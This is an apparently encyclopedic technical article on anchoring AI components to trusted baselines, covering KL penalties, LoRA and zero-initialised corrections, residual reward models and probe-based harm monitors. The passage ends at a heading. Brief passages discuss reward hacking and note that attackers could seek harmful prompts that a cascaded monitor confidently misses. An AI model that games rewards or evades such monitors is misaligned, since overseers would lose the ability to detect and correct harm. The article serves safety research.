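# Starting learned safety components at a trusted baseline and limiting their drift from it

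## What it means to start at a baseline and penalize drift

Anchoring is a family of machine-learning techniques that limit how far training can move a learned component from a simpler or better-understood starting point. This starting point, called the *baseline*, is the model, rule or function that the component exactly equals before the first training step. Designers penalize or cap the component's *drift*, which is any departure from the baseline in outputs, internal activations or weights. The appeal for AI safety is that people who understand the baseline may already understand most of a component that has stayed close to it.

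Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, built an early and much-copied example at OpenAI. They took a version of the language model GPT-2, made a copy, and froze the original. Paid labellers picked the best of four continuations of each prompt, and from those picks the researchers trained a scorer. Then they trained the copy by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward) to write text that the scorer rated highly. The copy did not get credit for the full score, though. For a prompt $x$ and an output $y$, its reward was

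$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

Here $r$ is the score, $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the copy's probability of producing the output, $\rho(y\mid x)$ is the frozen original's probability of producing it, and $\beta$ is the penalty strength. For news summaries, the researchers set $\beta$ to 0.1. If training made the copy 1,000 times more likely than the original to write a particular summary, that summary lost $0.1 \times \ln 1{,}000$, or about 0.69 points of reward, on a scale where scores of the original's own outputs had a standard deviation of 1.

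When the copy was trained with 5,000 human comparisons to write cheerful text, labellers preferred its continuations to the original's 88 percent of the time. The penalty mattered because, without it, the copy wrote strings like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily" on a similar task scored by a sentiment classifier.

The idea predates 2019. *Sequence Tutor* (2016), by Natasha Jaques and colleagues, trained sequence models for reward while keeping them close to the original. Lambert reports in *Regularization*, a chapter of a textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, that most implementations of the method still used a penalty on drift in 2026.

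### Policies, reward models and monitors

The copy in that experiment is the part of the system that acts. It is a *policy*, a model seen as a rule that assigns probabilities to possible outputs or actions. Its baseline is the model that the designers copied. The training code measures drift from a frozen copy of that baseline, called the *reference model*. According to Lambert, the reference is most often a model already tuned to follow instructions, but it can also be a checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning. "The original" may therefore already have had a good deal of reward training.

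The scorer is a *reward model*, a learned function that scores outputs and supplies the signal for training a policy. Most reward models have no baseline in the strict sense. Ziegler and colleagues built theirs from the body of the language model and a final layer of random numbers, so its first scores were meaningless. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) calls this construction common practice and warns that the random layer can distort what the body learned earlier. The paper's remedy is to keep training the body to generate text while it learns to score. This limits drift inside the network, even though the scores had no sensible starting point to stay near.

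A reward model with a real baseline looks different. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, begin with a reward function that a person writes by hand. For a traffic task it might be average speed, which cars can raise by blocking the on-ramps of a highway. The method leaves the written function alone and adds a learned correction $g$, which is zero everywhere at the start:

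$$\hat r = \hat r_{\text{written}} + g$$

The method then gathers people's preferences between pairs of recorded runs and fits $g$ to them, with a penalty that depends on whether the written function already ranked the pair correctly. If it did, the penalty pushes $g$ toward zero on both runs. If it did not, the penalty applies only to the run that people preferred, which favors correcting the ranking by lowering the other run's score. Both penalties weaken over successive rounds, in case the written function is wrong in ways that this scheme was not designed to handle.

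A *monitor* is a learned component that reads a model's outputs or activations and reports on them to overseers. Some monitors are language models that judge text. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, point out that these are expensive to run on every request when most requests are harmless. The cheap alternative is a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The simplest probe is linear:

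$$s = w_0 + z^\top w$$

where $z$ is a list of activations averaged over the prompt, $w$ holds one learned weight for each of them, and a higher $s$ means a higher estimated probability that the prompt is harmful.

Oldfield and colleagues train a linear probe, freeze it, and then train extra terms that multiply activations together in pairs, triples and so on. Removing the extra terms recovers the linear probe exactly. In one mode, the extra terms run only when the linear score is ambiguous, so clear cases keep the baseline's score.

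### Starting there and staying there

Starting a component exactly at its baseline and keeping it nearby afterwards are largely independent design choices, though they are easy to confuse. Copying a model determines how the copy behaves at step zero, but doesn't limit how far it can drift by step one thousand.

Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, a popular training tool, starts a model at its baseline but by default does not penalize drift from it. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method whose original formula includes a drift penalty, but the tool sets the penalty's coefficient, $\beta$, to 0.0 unless the user changes it. The documentation cites studies that found the penalty inessential and describes leaving it out as common practice. The tool also logs divergence from the reference model only when $\beta$ is nonzero, so a user who accepts the default loses that measurement too. Divergence can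 still be logged without the penalty. Lambert's *Lecture 10* shows a run with $\beta$ at zero in which the logged divergence rises and then wanders.

Some established methods keep a model near a reference policy without requiring it to start there. *Don't Forget Your Teacher* (Nazari, Jahani and colleagues, 2019) trains a "student" policy to lower its costs while capping its divergence from a "teacher", which can be whatever procedure an organization already follows. The student may start with the teacher's weights, but the cap doesn't require it. *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adds a pull toward a teacher. The strength of that pull can change during training, and the student isn't meant to end up identical to the teacher. More recently, Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* trains a student on its token-by-token divergence from a separate teacher. The teacher in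 these methods is a baseline only if the student starts as a copy of it.

If a system starts exactly at the baseline, an overseer knows how it behaved before training, but the system that gets deployed is the trained one. A drift penalty gives her some assurance about the deployed system, but how much depends on $\beta$, on how the code measures drift, and on which prompts the measurement covers.

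### KL divergence and its two orders

The usual measure of drift in a policy is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same set of outputs,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The value is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The RLHF Book's *Q&A 2* describes it as wasted code length, the extra length needed to encode data from $P$ with a code designed for $Q$.

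Take a baseline that gives two possible answers with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and a trained policy that gives each with probability 0.5. With the trained policy first,

$$0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx -0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 \text{ nats}$$

and with the baseline first,

$$0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.53 - 0.16 = 0.37 \text{ nats}$$

KL divergence can change when the two distributions are swapped, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense, and anyone who quotes a figure has to say which order they used.

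Reinforcement learning of language models normally puts the trained policy first in the KL divergence, which is called *reverse* KL. This averages over the trained policy's own outputs, and the penalty is large wherever that policy favours outputs that the reference model would almost never produce. If the baseline above had given the second answer probability zero, the reverse divergence would be infinite, while the *forward* divergence, which puts the baseline first, would be only 0.69 nats. Nazari and colleagues used the forward order in most of their experiments because it leaves the student free to try actions that the teacher never takes.

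The reverse divergence penalizes the opposite kind of change only lightly. Suppose training removes the second answer altogether, so that the policy always gives the first. The reverse divergence is then about 0.11 nats, and the forward divergence is infinite. Most training runs use the reverse divergence, so they would barely penalize the complete loss of the rare answer, even if it was a warning to the user.

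Nobody can compute the full sum for real text, because there are too many possible sequences. Training code estimates it instead. The policy writes an output, the reference model assigns a probability to each of the same tokens (the word fragments in which language models write), and the code adds up the differences between the two log-probabilities. In the two-answer example this estimate is −0.59 whenever the policy happens to give the first answer and 1.61 whenever it gives the second, which averages to the correct 0.51. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, call this estimator K1 and compare it with another, K3. For each token K3 is

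$$r - 1 - \log r$$

where $r$ is the reference model's probability divided by the policy's. The same two answers now give 0.21 and 0.81. The average is still 0.51, but the estimates scatter less and none is negative.

Even a correct estimate can produce a penalty that doesn't work, depending on where the code applies it. Some code subtracts the estimate from the reward, while other code adds it directly to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Shah and colleagues show that K1 in the loss does not, on average, move the policy toward the reference. Its gradient is the average slope of the policy's log-probabilities over its own samples, which is always zero because probabilities must sum to one. A developer could include this penalty with $\beta$ set to 1 and still have no anchoring. Of the four combinations they analysed, only K1 in the reward gave the right gradient on average.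 K3 in the loss, which GRPO uses, gave a biased gradient but trained stably, and K3 in the reward led to collapse.

Ziegler and colleagues sometimes chose a target divergence and let the code adjust $\beta$, by at most 2 percent per update, until the policy settled at that target. For cheerful continuations, the target was 10 nats over 24 tokens, or about 0.4 nats per token, somewhat less than in the two-answer example. Over a whole continuation, 10 nats means that a typical output was about 22,000 times more likely under the trained policy than under the original.

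### Known baselines and trusted ones

This arithmetic is the same whether or not the baseline is any good. A baseline is known if people can run or read it, but it is *trusted* only if they also have grounds to rely on it, such as test results or a long record of use.

The 2019 experiment shows that a developer can have every weight of a baseline model and still be unable to rely on it. OpenAI's baseline, GPT-2, was reasonable for fluent English but bad for facts. When the researchers checked 30 of its summaries on each of two datasets, they judged 6 accurate each time. The trained policy produced 26 and 29 accurate summaries, largely because it had learned to copy whole sentences from the source. The samples were small, but the gap was large, and drifting from the baseline improved accuracy.

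A readable baseline is not necessarily trustworthy either. Anyone can read a hand-written reward function, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues assume that it is wrong somewhere. A status-quo procedure of the kind Nazari and colleagues have in mind is easier to trust, because the people who run it have seen it work, at least under the conditions they have met so far.

### What "aiding oversight" could mean

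People who claim that anchoring helps overseers often conflate three possible benefits. Anchoring might limit harm, because a policy kept near a baseline will rarely do something dangerous if the baseline rarely does it. It might keep outputs readable to people and monitors. Or it might let overseers inspect only what changed and treat the rest as already checked.

An accident at OpenAI shows the difference between the first two. Ziegler and colleagues describe a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would probably have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so training still pulled the model toward natural language while rewarding the outputs that labellers rated worst. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and found out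 when training had finished. The penalty for straying from ordinary English had helped keep the text readable.

A KL penalty alone isn't enough to let someone inspect only the change from the baseline. It limits changes in a policy's outputs, but even a small change in outputs can come from changes throughout the network. A separate correction like $g$, or an adapter (a small trainable module added to a frozen network), keeps the change in one place. That change may still be hard to understand, since $g$ is itself a neural network.

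Researchers and developers disagree about how useful this anchoring is. Those who argue that it bounds harm treat the baseline as a prior belief that training only updates. This matches the Bayesian reading of KL penalties in Korbak's *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), which comes from his work with Ethan Perez and Christopher Buckley. Some critics object that the penalty tracks the probability of text, while harm depends on what the text brings about. Others doubt that the baseline deserves the trust, since staying close to a flawed model preserves its flaws. Some developers have concluded that a fixed anchor's drawbacks outweigh its benefits, including the makers of the Chinese model GLM-5, who by Lambert's account removed the penalty to speed up improvement from reinforcement learning.

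## How a component is built to equal its baseline at first

Designers who want to keep what training adds apart from the baseline don't train a copy. They freeze the baseline and train a separate correction beside it:

$$\text{output} = \text{baseline} + \text{correction}$$

The component equals its baseline at the first training step only if the correction is exactly zero on every input. The correction must also be able to learn, even though it initially has no effect on the output. Most of the designs below do this by making the correction a product of two factors and starting only one of them at zero.

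### Adapters and LoRA

Khazem (2026), in *AdapterTune*, adds corrections to a vision transformer, an image-recognition network built as a stack of similar blocks. After each block comes a small adapter. It takes the block's activations $h$, compresses them to a much shorter list, applies a fixed curved function $\phi$, expands the result to the original length and adds it back:

$$h' = h + W_{\text{up}}\,\phi(W_{\text{down}}\,h)$$

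The compressing weights $W_{\text{down}}$ start as small random numbers and the expanding weights $W_{\text{up}}$ start at zero. The expansion therefore outputs only zeros at first, so $h' = h$ for every image. This makes the network's internal features match the baseline exactly at the start, but not its predictions, because each new dataset also needs its own final classification layer. (This description omits some constant terms, which also start at zero, and a scale factor that is normally 1.)

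Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, put the correction in the weights instead. A layer of a language model multiplies its input by a large matrix $W_0$. LoRA freezes that matrix and adds the product of two thin ones:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

Suppose $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million entries. If $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, together they have only 65,536 entries. The number 8 is the *rank* of the correction, which can change the layer's output in at most 8 independent directions. Hu and colleagues could cut the number of trainable weights for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 by a factor of 10,000 and the memory needed for training by a factor of three.

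Designers usually fill $A$ with small random numbers and $B$ with zeros, so $BA$ starts at zero. *BaLoRA* (2026) still describes this as the usual initialization.

### Why a zero correction can learn

Training by gradient descent moves each weight against the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. Write $G$ for the slope of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to the whole matrix $W$. The chain rule then gives

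$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial B} = G A^\top \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A} = B^\top G$$

When $B$ is zero, the gradient for $A$ is also zero, so the first step leaves $A$ unchanged. The gradient for $B$ has $A$ as a factor rather than $B$, so the first step does change $B$. Both matrices can learn from the second step onward.

Single numbers make this easier to follow. Let the frozen weight be $w_0 = 1$, with $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0$. The input is 1, the target is 2, and the loss is half the squared error. The output is $1 + 0 \times 0.5 = 1$, so the error is $-1$. The slope for $b$ is the error times $a$, or $-0.5$, and a step size of 0.1 takes $b$ to 0.05. The slope for $a$ is the error times $b$, which is zero. After one step the effective weight is

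$$1 + 0.05 \times 0.5 = 1.025$$

Training $w_0$ directly would have taken it to 1.1. On the second step, $b$ reaches about 0.099 and $a$ changes for the first time, to about 0.505. The effective weight is then 1.050.

If $a$ had also started at zero, both slopes would be zero and would stay zero on every later step, even though the output was still wrong. *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* (2024) identifies this as a saddle point, where the surface is flat although the loss would fall if $a$ and $b$ rose together. The designer therefore has to leave one factor nonzero, either $a$ or $b$. Both choices start from the pretrained model, but they train differently when the network is very wide. Among the experiments reviewed in *CoLA* (2025), one found little difference between the two choices, and another found that zeroing $B$ generally gave better results.

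Having one nonzero factor doesn't guarantee that there is anything to learn. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks*, study the effect of inserting a new block with zero output into a network that has finished training. The gradient for the network's old weights may already be zero, but the new block can still help if some small change to its weights would lower the average loss on the training task. In that case, Cheng and colleagues prove that a model with lower loss exists close to the old one. If no such change exists, the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement. Even when the loss on the training task falls, the model can become less safe.

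### Zero convolutions and gates

The correction can be a large network in its own right. Zhang, Rao and Agrawala (2023), in *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, built ControlNet, which lets people steer the image generator Stable Diffusion with a sketch, a depth map or a human pose. They froze the generator, copied 13 of its 25 blocks and trained the copies to read the sketch. Each copy connects to the frozen network through "zero convolutions", layers that mix the channels of an image at each point and whose weights all start at zero. For a single block the arrangement is

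$$y = F(x) + Z_2\big(F'(x + Z_1(c))\big)$$

where $F$ is the frozen block, $F'$ is its trainable copy, $c$ is the encoded sketch, and $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are the zero convolutions. At the first step $Z_2$ outputs zero, which leaves $F(x)$.

$Z_2$, at the output end, learns first. Its gradient depends on the output of $F'$, which isn't zero because $F'$ is a copy of a working block. The gradients for $F'$ and $Z_1$ pass back through the weights of $Z_2$, which start at zero, so $F'$ and $Z_1$ don't begin to learn until those weights have changed.

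When Zhang and colleagues replaced the zero convolutions with ordinary, randomly initialized layers, performance dropped to about that of a much weaker design that used a single layer in place of each copied block. They concluded that training had destroyed the abilities the copy inherited. Their evidence was a set of sample images for one sketch under four kinds of prompt, which shows that the failure can happen but not how often it does.

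Starting exactly at the baseline didn't make ControlNet depart from it gradually. The model produced good images throughout training, but at first they didn't match the sketch. Then they abruptly began to match it, usually within the first 10,000 steps (at step 6,133 in the example that Zhang and colleagues show). Someone checking only image quality would not have noticed the change.

A cheaper way to start at zero is to multiply a whole layer by one learned number. Bachlechner, Majumder and colleagues (2020), in *ReZero is All You Need*, give layer $i$ of a network the form

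$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \alpha_i F_i(x_i)$$

and start every gate $\alpha_i$ at zero. Each layer then passes its input along unchanged. The gate learns first, because its slope depends on $F_i(x_i)$. The weights inside $F_i$ have slopes multiplied by $\alpha_i$, so they begin to learn only once the gate has opened.

The baseline in this case is a network that does nothing. That is simple and fully understood, but it isn't something anyone would rely on, and the purpose was to make very deep networks trainable. Bachlechner and colleagues explain the problem with a chain of $L$ layers that share one weight $w$ and one gate $\alpha$:

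$$x_L = (1 + \alpha w)^L\, x_0$$

With $\alpha = 1$, $w = 1$ and 30 layers, the chain multiplies its input by about a billion, and training is stable only with extremely small steps. With $\alpha = 0$ the output equals the input at any depth. Using these gates, the researchers trained language models 120 layers deep, and a 12-layer model reached a set level of performance 56 percent faster than the standard design. They also report that one of their image models, although it started exactly at its baseline like the others, diverged easily unless the gates had a small, constant learning rate.

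### What an exact zero is worth in training

Khazem compared starting weights at zero with starting them at small random values (standard deviation 0.0001) on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Over three runs each, average accuracy was 97.61 percent from zero and 97.59 percent from random values. In the paper's discussion, Khazem describes the random start as slightly better on average in this setting, which doesn't match those figures, but a difference of 0.02 points is too small to mean much either way. Accuracy varied less across the runs that started at zero, with a standard deviation of 0.02 points against 0.10. With only three runs each, this is weak evidence that a zero start is more reliable.

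The size of the random weights probably explains the apparent conflict between that result and ControlNet's collapse. Weights of around 0.0001 barely disturb the baseline, while ordinary random layers overwhelm it with noise.

*Beyond Zero Initialization* (2025) reports that starting both $A$ and $B$ at nonzero values in LoRA made training less sensitive to the learning rate and generally more accurate, especially at low learning rates. Accuracy alone is therefore not a strong reason to insist on an exact zero. An exact zero still helps with oversight, because every test already run on the baseline also applies to the component at step zero.

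A designer can have nonzero factors and an exact start together by subtracting the initial product from the frozen weights:

$$W = (W_0 - B_0A_0) + BA$$

In the example with single numbers, if $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.4$, lowering the frozen weight to 0.8 keeps the effective weight at $0.8 + 0.2 = 1$. Both factors can now learn from the first step. Several newer versions of LoRA adjust the frozen weight this way, often choosing $A_0$ and $B_0$ from the main components of $W_0$.

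The subtraction makes the adapter awkward to deploy. According to *GoRA* (2025), recomputing the initial product later is infeasible if it came from random numbers or the original training data. The alternative is to store an extra set of weights, as *TLoRA* (2026) notes. A more serious problem for an overseer is that deleting the trained adapter leaves the altered frozen weight of 0.8, which nobody has tested, instead of the original 1.

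Painter (2024), in *Towards a More Complete Theory of Function Preserving Transforms*, widens a network by adding new units in identical pairs, which avoids both the zeros and the subtraction. Both units in a pair compute the same value $h$, and the next layer multiplies one by $u$ and the other by $-u$, so they cancel. The first training step moves both multipliers by the same amount $\delta$, and the pair then contributes $(u+\delta)h + (-u+\delta)h = 2\delta h$. If the old weights stay frozen, removing both units restores the baseline.

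### A written reward plus a learned offset

The correction that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added to a traffic reward has this same form. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, use a close relative of it to train robots:

$$\hat r(s,a) = r^0(s,a) + r'(s,a)$$

Here $s$ is the robot's situation and $a$ is its action. The prior reward $r^0$ can be an engineer's formula, such as the negative distance between the gripper and the object. It can also be code from a language model or a reward learned from demonstrations. The offset $r'$ is a neural network that takes the value of $r^0$ as one of its inputs.

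Cao and colleagues derive the training objective by *maximum a posteriori* estimation, which means choosing the reward function that is most probable given both the data and a prior belief. The prior belief is a bell curve centred on $r^0$ with spread $\sigma$. The data are comparisons between pairs of short clips of the robot's behaviour. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for such choices, turns the total rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ of two clips into a probability that a judge prefers the first:

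$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

The most probable reward function is then the one that minimizes

$$-\sum \log P(\text{preferred clip wins}) \;+\; \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum (r')^2$$

The second term is a drift penalty, which is strong when $\sigma$ is small, meaning that the designer is very confident in the prior reward. In practice, Cao and colleagues replaced this penalty with a cap by passing the offset through $\tanh$, which keeps it between $-1$ and $1$. A network with ordinary random weights would produce offsets that start near zero, but zeroing its last layer would make them start at exactly zero, since $\tanh(0) = 0$.

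Keeping the prior reward separate improved results. In a simulated task where a robot arm had to press a button, a reward model learned from demonstrations and then fine-tuned on preferences stalled at 20 percent success, because its gradients nearly vanished when the training objective changed. The same reward, frozen and given an offset, reached 100 percent. The prior reward also made training less sensitive to wrong labels. When 10 percent of the preferences were wrong, the method without a prior succeeded 16 percent of the time, and the method with a hand-written prior succeeded 98.8 percent of the time. With 15 percent wrong, the success rates were 2.3 and 46 percent.

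On a physical robot arm, policies trained for 800,000 steps in simulation picked up a cube and carried it to a target in 95 percent of attempts with the prior and in none without it. In nearly all of these experiments, a program that knew the true reward supplied the preferences. People supplied them only in a window-opening task, where five volunteers made 400 comparisons in each run, and the prior helped there too.

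Cao and colleagues also tried reversing the sign of the prior reward, so that it favoured the wrong behaviour. The robot still learned to press the button every time. It also learned a door-unlocking task, though more slowly than with no prior at all. This mechanism can correct a bad prior reward, but it would also let bad preferences overturn a good one, which should worry an engineer who hopes the cap will preserve it.

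The cap was too large relative to the prior to restrain the offset. Each clip in these experiments lasted 50 steps. If the prior varies by at most one point per step, it can separate two clips by at most 50 points. The offset can add up to 50 points to one clip and subtract up to 50 from the other, which changes the difference between them by up to 100 points and can reverse any ranking the prior makes. Cao and colleagues designed it this way, and they rescale any prior whose spread is too large for the offset to correct.

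A tighter cap guarantees that training preserves the baseline's larger score gaps. If a correction can never exceed $c$ in either direction, the difference between two scores can change by at most $2c$, so training cannot reverse a gap larger than $2c$. With a cap of 0.1, no set of labels can reverse a gap of 0.3, even if the labels are mistaken or malicious. The cap also prevents training from correcting a gap that large when the baseline has the order wrong.

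### The reward inside a policy

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a policy on pairs of answers without building a separate reward model. It treats the policy's own probabilities as a reward:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

As before, $\pi$ is the policy, $\rho$ is the frozen reference model and $\beta$ is the penalty strength. The formula comes from solving the KL-penalized training problem for the reward instead of the policy. If a policy is optimal for some reward under that penalty, the reward of each answer equals this expression plus an amount that depends only on the prompt. That amount cancels when DPO compares two answers to the same prompt.

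Rearranging the formula gives the baseline-plus-correction form again, this time in log-probabilities:

$$\log \pi(y\mid x) = \log \rho(y\mid x) + \frac{\hat r(x,y)}{\beta}$$

When training starts, the policy is a copy of the reference model. The ratio is therefore 1 for every answer, and its logarithm and the implied reward are both zero. The Bradley–Terry formula then predicts a 50 percent chance that a labeller prefers either answer. Training can still begin, because the loss falls if the policy makes the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the policy doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other. The implied rewards become about 0.07 and $-0.07$, and the predicted chance that the labeller prefers the preferred answer rises to about 53.5 percent.

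DPO does not cap this correction. If the data always favour one answer over another, the loss keeps falling as the gap between their implied rewards grows.

### A probe plus higher-order terms

The monitor that Oldfield and colleagues built adds its correction to a linear probe. In full, its score is

$$s = w_0 + z^\top w + \sum_{k=2}^{5}\,\sum_{r=1}^{64} \lambda_{kr}\,(z^\top u_{kr})^k$$

The first two terms are the probe. Each remaining term takes a weighted sum of the activations $z$, raises it to the power $k$ and multiplies the result by a learned number $\lambda$. Raising the sum to a power multiplies activations together, which lets the monitor respond to combinations that are more informative than the activations taken separately.

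After the probe, Oldfield and colleagues train and freeze one power at a time, up to the fifth. Setting each new $\lambda$ to zero would make every stage start exactly equal to the previous one, and learning could still begin for the same reason as in LoRA. Because of the staged training, a user can later cut the sum off after any power and still have a working classifier. When they trained all the terms together instead, the shortened versions were unreliable.

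The monitors were trained on WildGuardMix, a collection of nearly 87,000 harmful and harmless prompts, many of them written to fool safety systems. The table shows test results on four language models. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts that a monitor catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 100.

| Model monitored | Linear probe (F1) | Probe plus higher terms (F1) |
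|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.53 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 86.70 | 88.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 84.48 |

The correction helped every time, but only slightly, and hardly at all on Qwen3. Results were better on held-out prompts from the training collection, where the extra terms raised Qwen3's score from 95.77 to 97.62, but almost none of that gain carried over to the test set. Gains were larger than average for some kinds of harm. For prompts seeking private information about individuals, the full monitor on Gemma was almost 10 percentage points more accurate than the probe.

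Oldfield and colleagues also tested the Gemma monitors on datasets not used in training. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, the extra terms cut the share of harmless prompts wrongly flagged from 12.5 to 8.0 percent and helped the monitor catch slightly more of the toxic ones. Still, more than half of the prompts the full monitor flagged were harmless by ToxicChat's labels. The researchers attribute this mainly to ToxicChat and the training data defining harm differently. The monitor had learned the training data's standard, and the extra terms only refined it.

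The correction is strikingly large for these gains. The probe for Gemma has 5,377 parameters, and the full monitor has about 1.38 million. The monitor is still tiny beside a language model used as a judge, but anyone inspecting what training added must examine over 250 times as many parameters as the probe has.

In the mode where the higher terms run only on ambiguous prompts, they can't change the probe's verdict on any others. With a threshold of 0.2, for example, the probe's verdict stands whenever it gives a probability of harm below 0.2 or above 0.8, however the higher terms were trained. In many of the tests, this mode worked about as well as running every term and used little more compute than the probe alone. Its weakness is that the higher terms never run on harmful prompts that the probe confidently rates as safe, and an attacker would look for such prompts.

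### Removing the correction, and where training ends

An overseer who distrusts a correction can remove it if training left everything else frozen and the correction is still separate. LoRA adapters make this easy during development, and *SPAFIT* (2024) notes that a user can switch a model between tasks by swapping adapters. In deployment, developers often add $BA$ into the main weights, because the combined matrix runs as fast as the original. Khazem points out that the merged model has the same structure as an unadapted one. A developer who kept the original weights can still recover the baseline, but an outsider who receives only the merged model can't, because they don't have the correction to subtract.

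Removable corrections can also end up on baselines they weren't trained for. Zhang and colleagues attached their ControlNets, without retraining, to versions of Stable Diffusion that hobbyists had modified, and the ControlNets still worked. This is convenient for artists, but for safety it means that testing a correction on one baseline, and testing a second baseline alone, may be of little help in predicting how the correction and the second baseline behave together.

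As with a plain copy, starting at the baseline does not limit how far training can move the component from it. In Khazem's study, the smallest network classified photographs of house numbers with 44.5 percent accuracy when only its final layer was trained. With adapters that started at zero and held less than 1 percent of the network's parameters, it reached 95.3 percent, close to the 97.2 percent achieved by retraining every weight. The same method can move a network just as far toward a bad result. This report later discusses even smaller adapters that changed a model's behaviour broadly.

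A low rank doesn't prevent this either, because it limits the number of directions in which a layer's output can change but not the size of the change.

In the example with single numbers, a penalty or a cap on the correction $c = ba$ limits where training ends. Without either, the effective weight rises from 1.025 after one step to about 1.80 after twenty, and then approaches the target of 2, as it would with no adapter. Adding a penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2}c^2$ to the loss makes the weight settle at 1.5. Capping $c$ at 0.3 instead stops it at 1.3. The first step takes the weight to 1.025 in all three cases, so an overseer watching only the start of training couldn't tell them apart.

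## The view that a drift penalty bounds harm

A drift penalty determines which policy training moves towards, as well as how fast it gets there. The baseline, the reward and the penalty strength $\beta$ together define a single best policy, which has an explicit formula. People who think that anchoring bounds harm rely on this formula. If the baseline almost never does something dangerous, they can use it to calculate how strongly the reward would have to favour that behaviour before the trained policy did it often.

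### The policy that training aims at

For a single prompt, training with a KL penalty looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)$$

This is the penalized reward that Ziegler and colleagues used, averaged over the policy's outputs, with $\rho$ again as the reference model. The reward $r$ is the *measured reward*, the score used in training. It may differ from the *true reward*, the value that the designers actually care about. The best policy is the baseline with each probability reweighted:

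$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Take any policy $\pi$ and write out its divergence from $\pi^*$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho) - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] + \log Z$$

The first two terms on the right are just $-J(\pi)/\beta$, so

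$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Since $\beta \log Z$ is the same for every policy, $J$ is largest when the divergence from $\pi^*$ is zero, which happens only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The baseline gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.299 and 0.001, and their measured rewards are 0, 1 and 10. The rare response might be an excellent answer that the baseline seldom produces, or it might be nonsense that the reward model scores too highly. With $\beta = 1$, the formula multiplies the three probabilities by 1, about 2.7 and about 22,000. Dividing by the total gives probabilities of 3.0, 3.5 and 93.6 percent. With $\beta = 5$, the multipliers are 1, 1.22 and 7.39, and the rare response has a final probability of 0.69 percent.

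Most of that change happens over a narrow range of $\beta$. The rare response still has a probability of only 11 percent at $\beta = 2$, but 94 percent at $\beta = 1$. A designer who doesn't know how much reward an unwanted response might earn can't tell whether a given $\beta$ is above or below that range.

If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, then $Z$ in the formula is at least 1, so no output can become more than $e^{R/\beta}$ times as likely as it was under the baseline. With $R = 10$ and $\beta = 5$, that is a factor of 7.4, so something the baseline does once in a million times stays below eight in a million. This is the strongest guarantee a KL penalty can provide, and it covers outputs that nobody thought to test. It requires an upper limit on the measured reward, which a reward model with heavy-tailed errors may not have in practice. It also requires training to reach $\pi^*$.

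Developers often train reasoning models with an automated checker that passes or fails each answer. Dymetman shows that with this reward, as $\beta$ shrinks toward zero, the best policy approaches the baseline restricted to passing answers, with their relative probabilities unchanged. If the baseline passes half the time, no answer can become more than twice as likely, however small $\beta$ is.

A real network may not be able to represent that ideal policy, and then the ceiling can fail. Dymetman's toy example has five outputs, of which three pass, and the baseline passes half the time. One candidate policy passes 93 percent of the time and closely matches the ideal. Another passes 98 percent of the time but puts 88 percent of its probability on a single answer, 4.9 times that answer's baseline probability. The second candidate scores higher on the penalized objective once $\beta$ falls below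 about 0.06, so if the network could represent only those two policies, successful training would produce a policy that exceeds the twofold ceiling.

### The baseline as a prior

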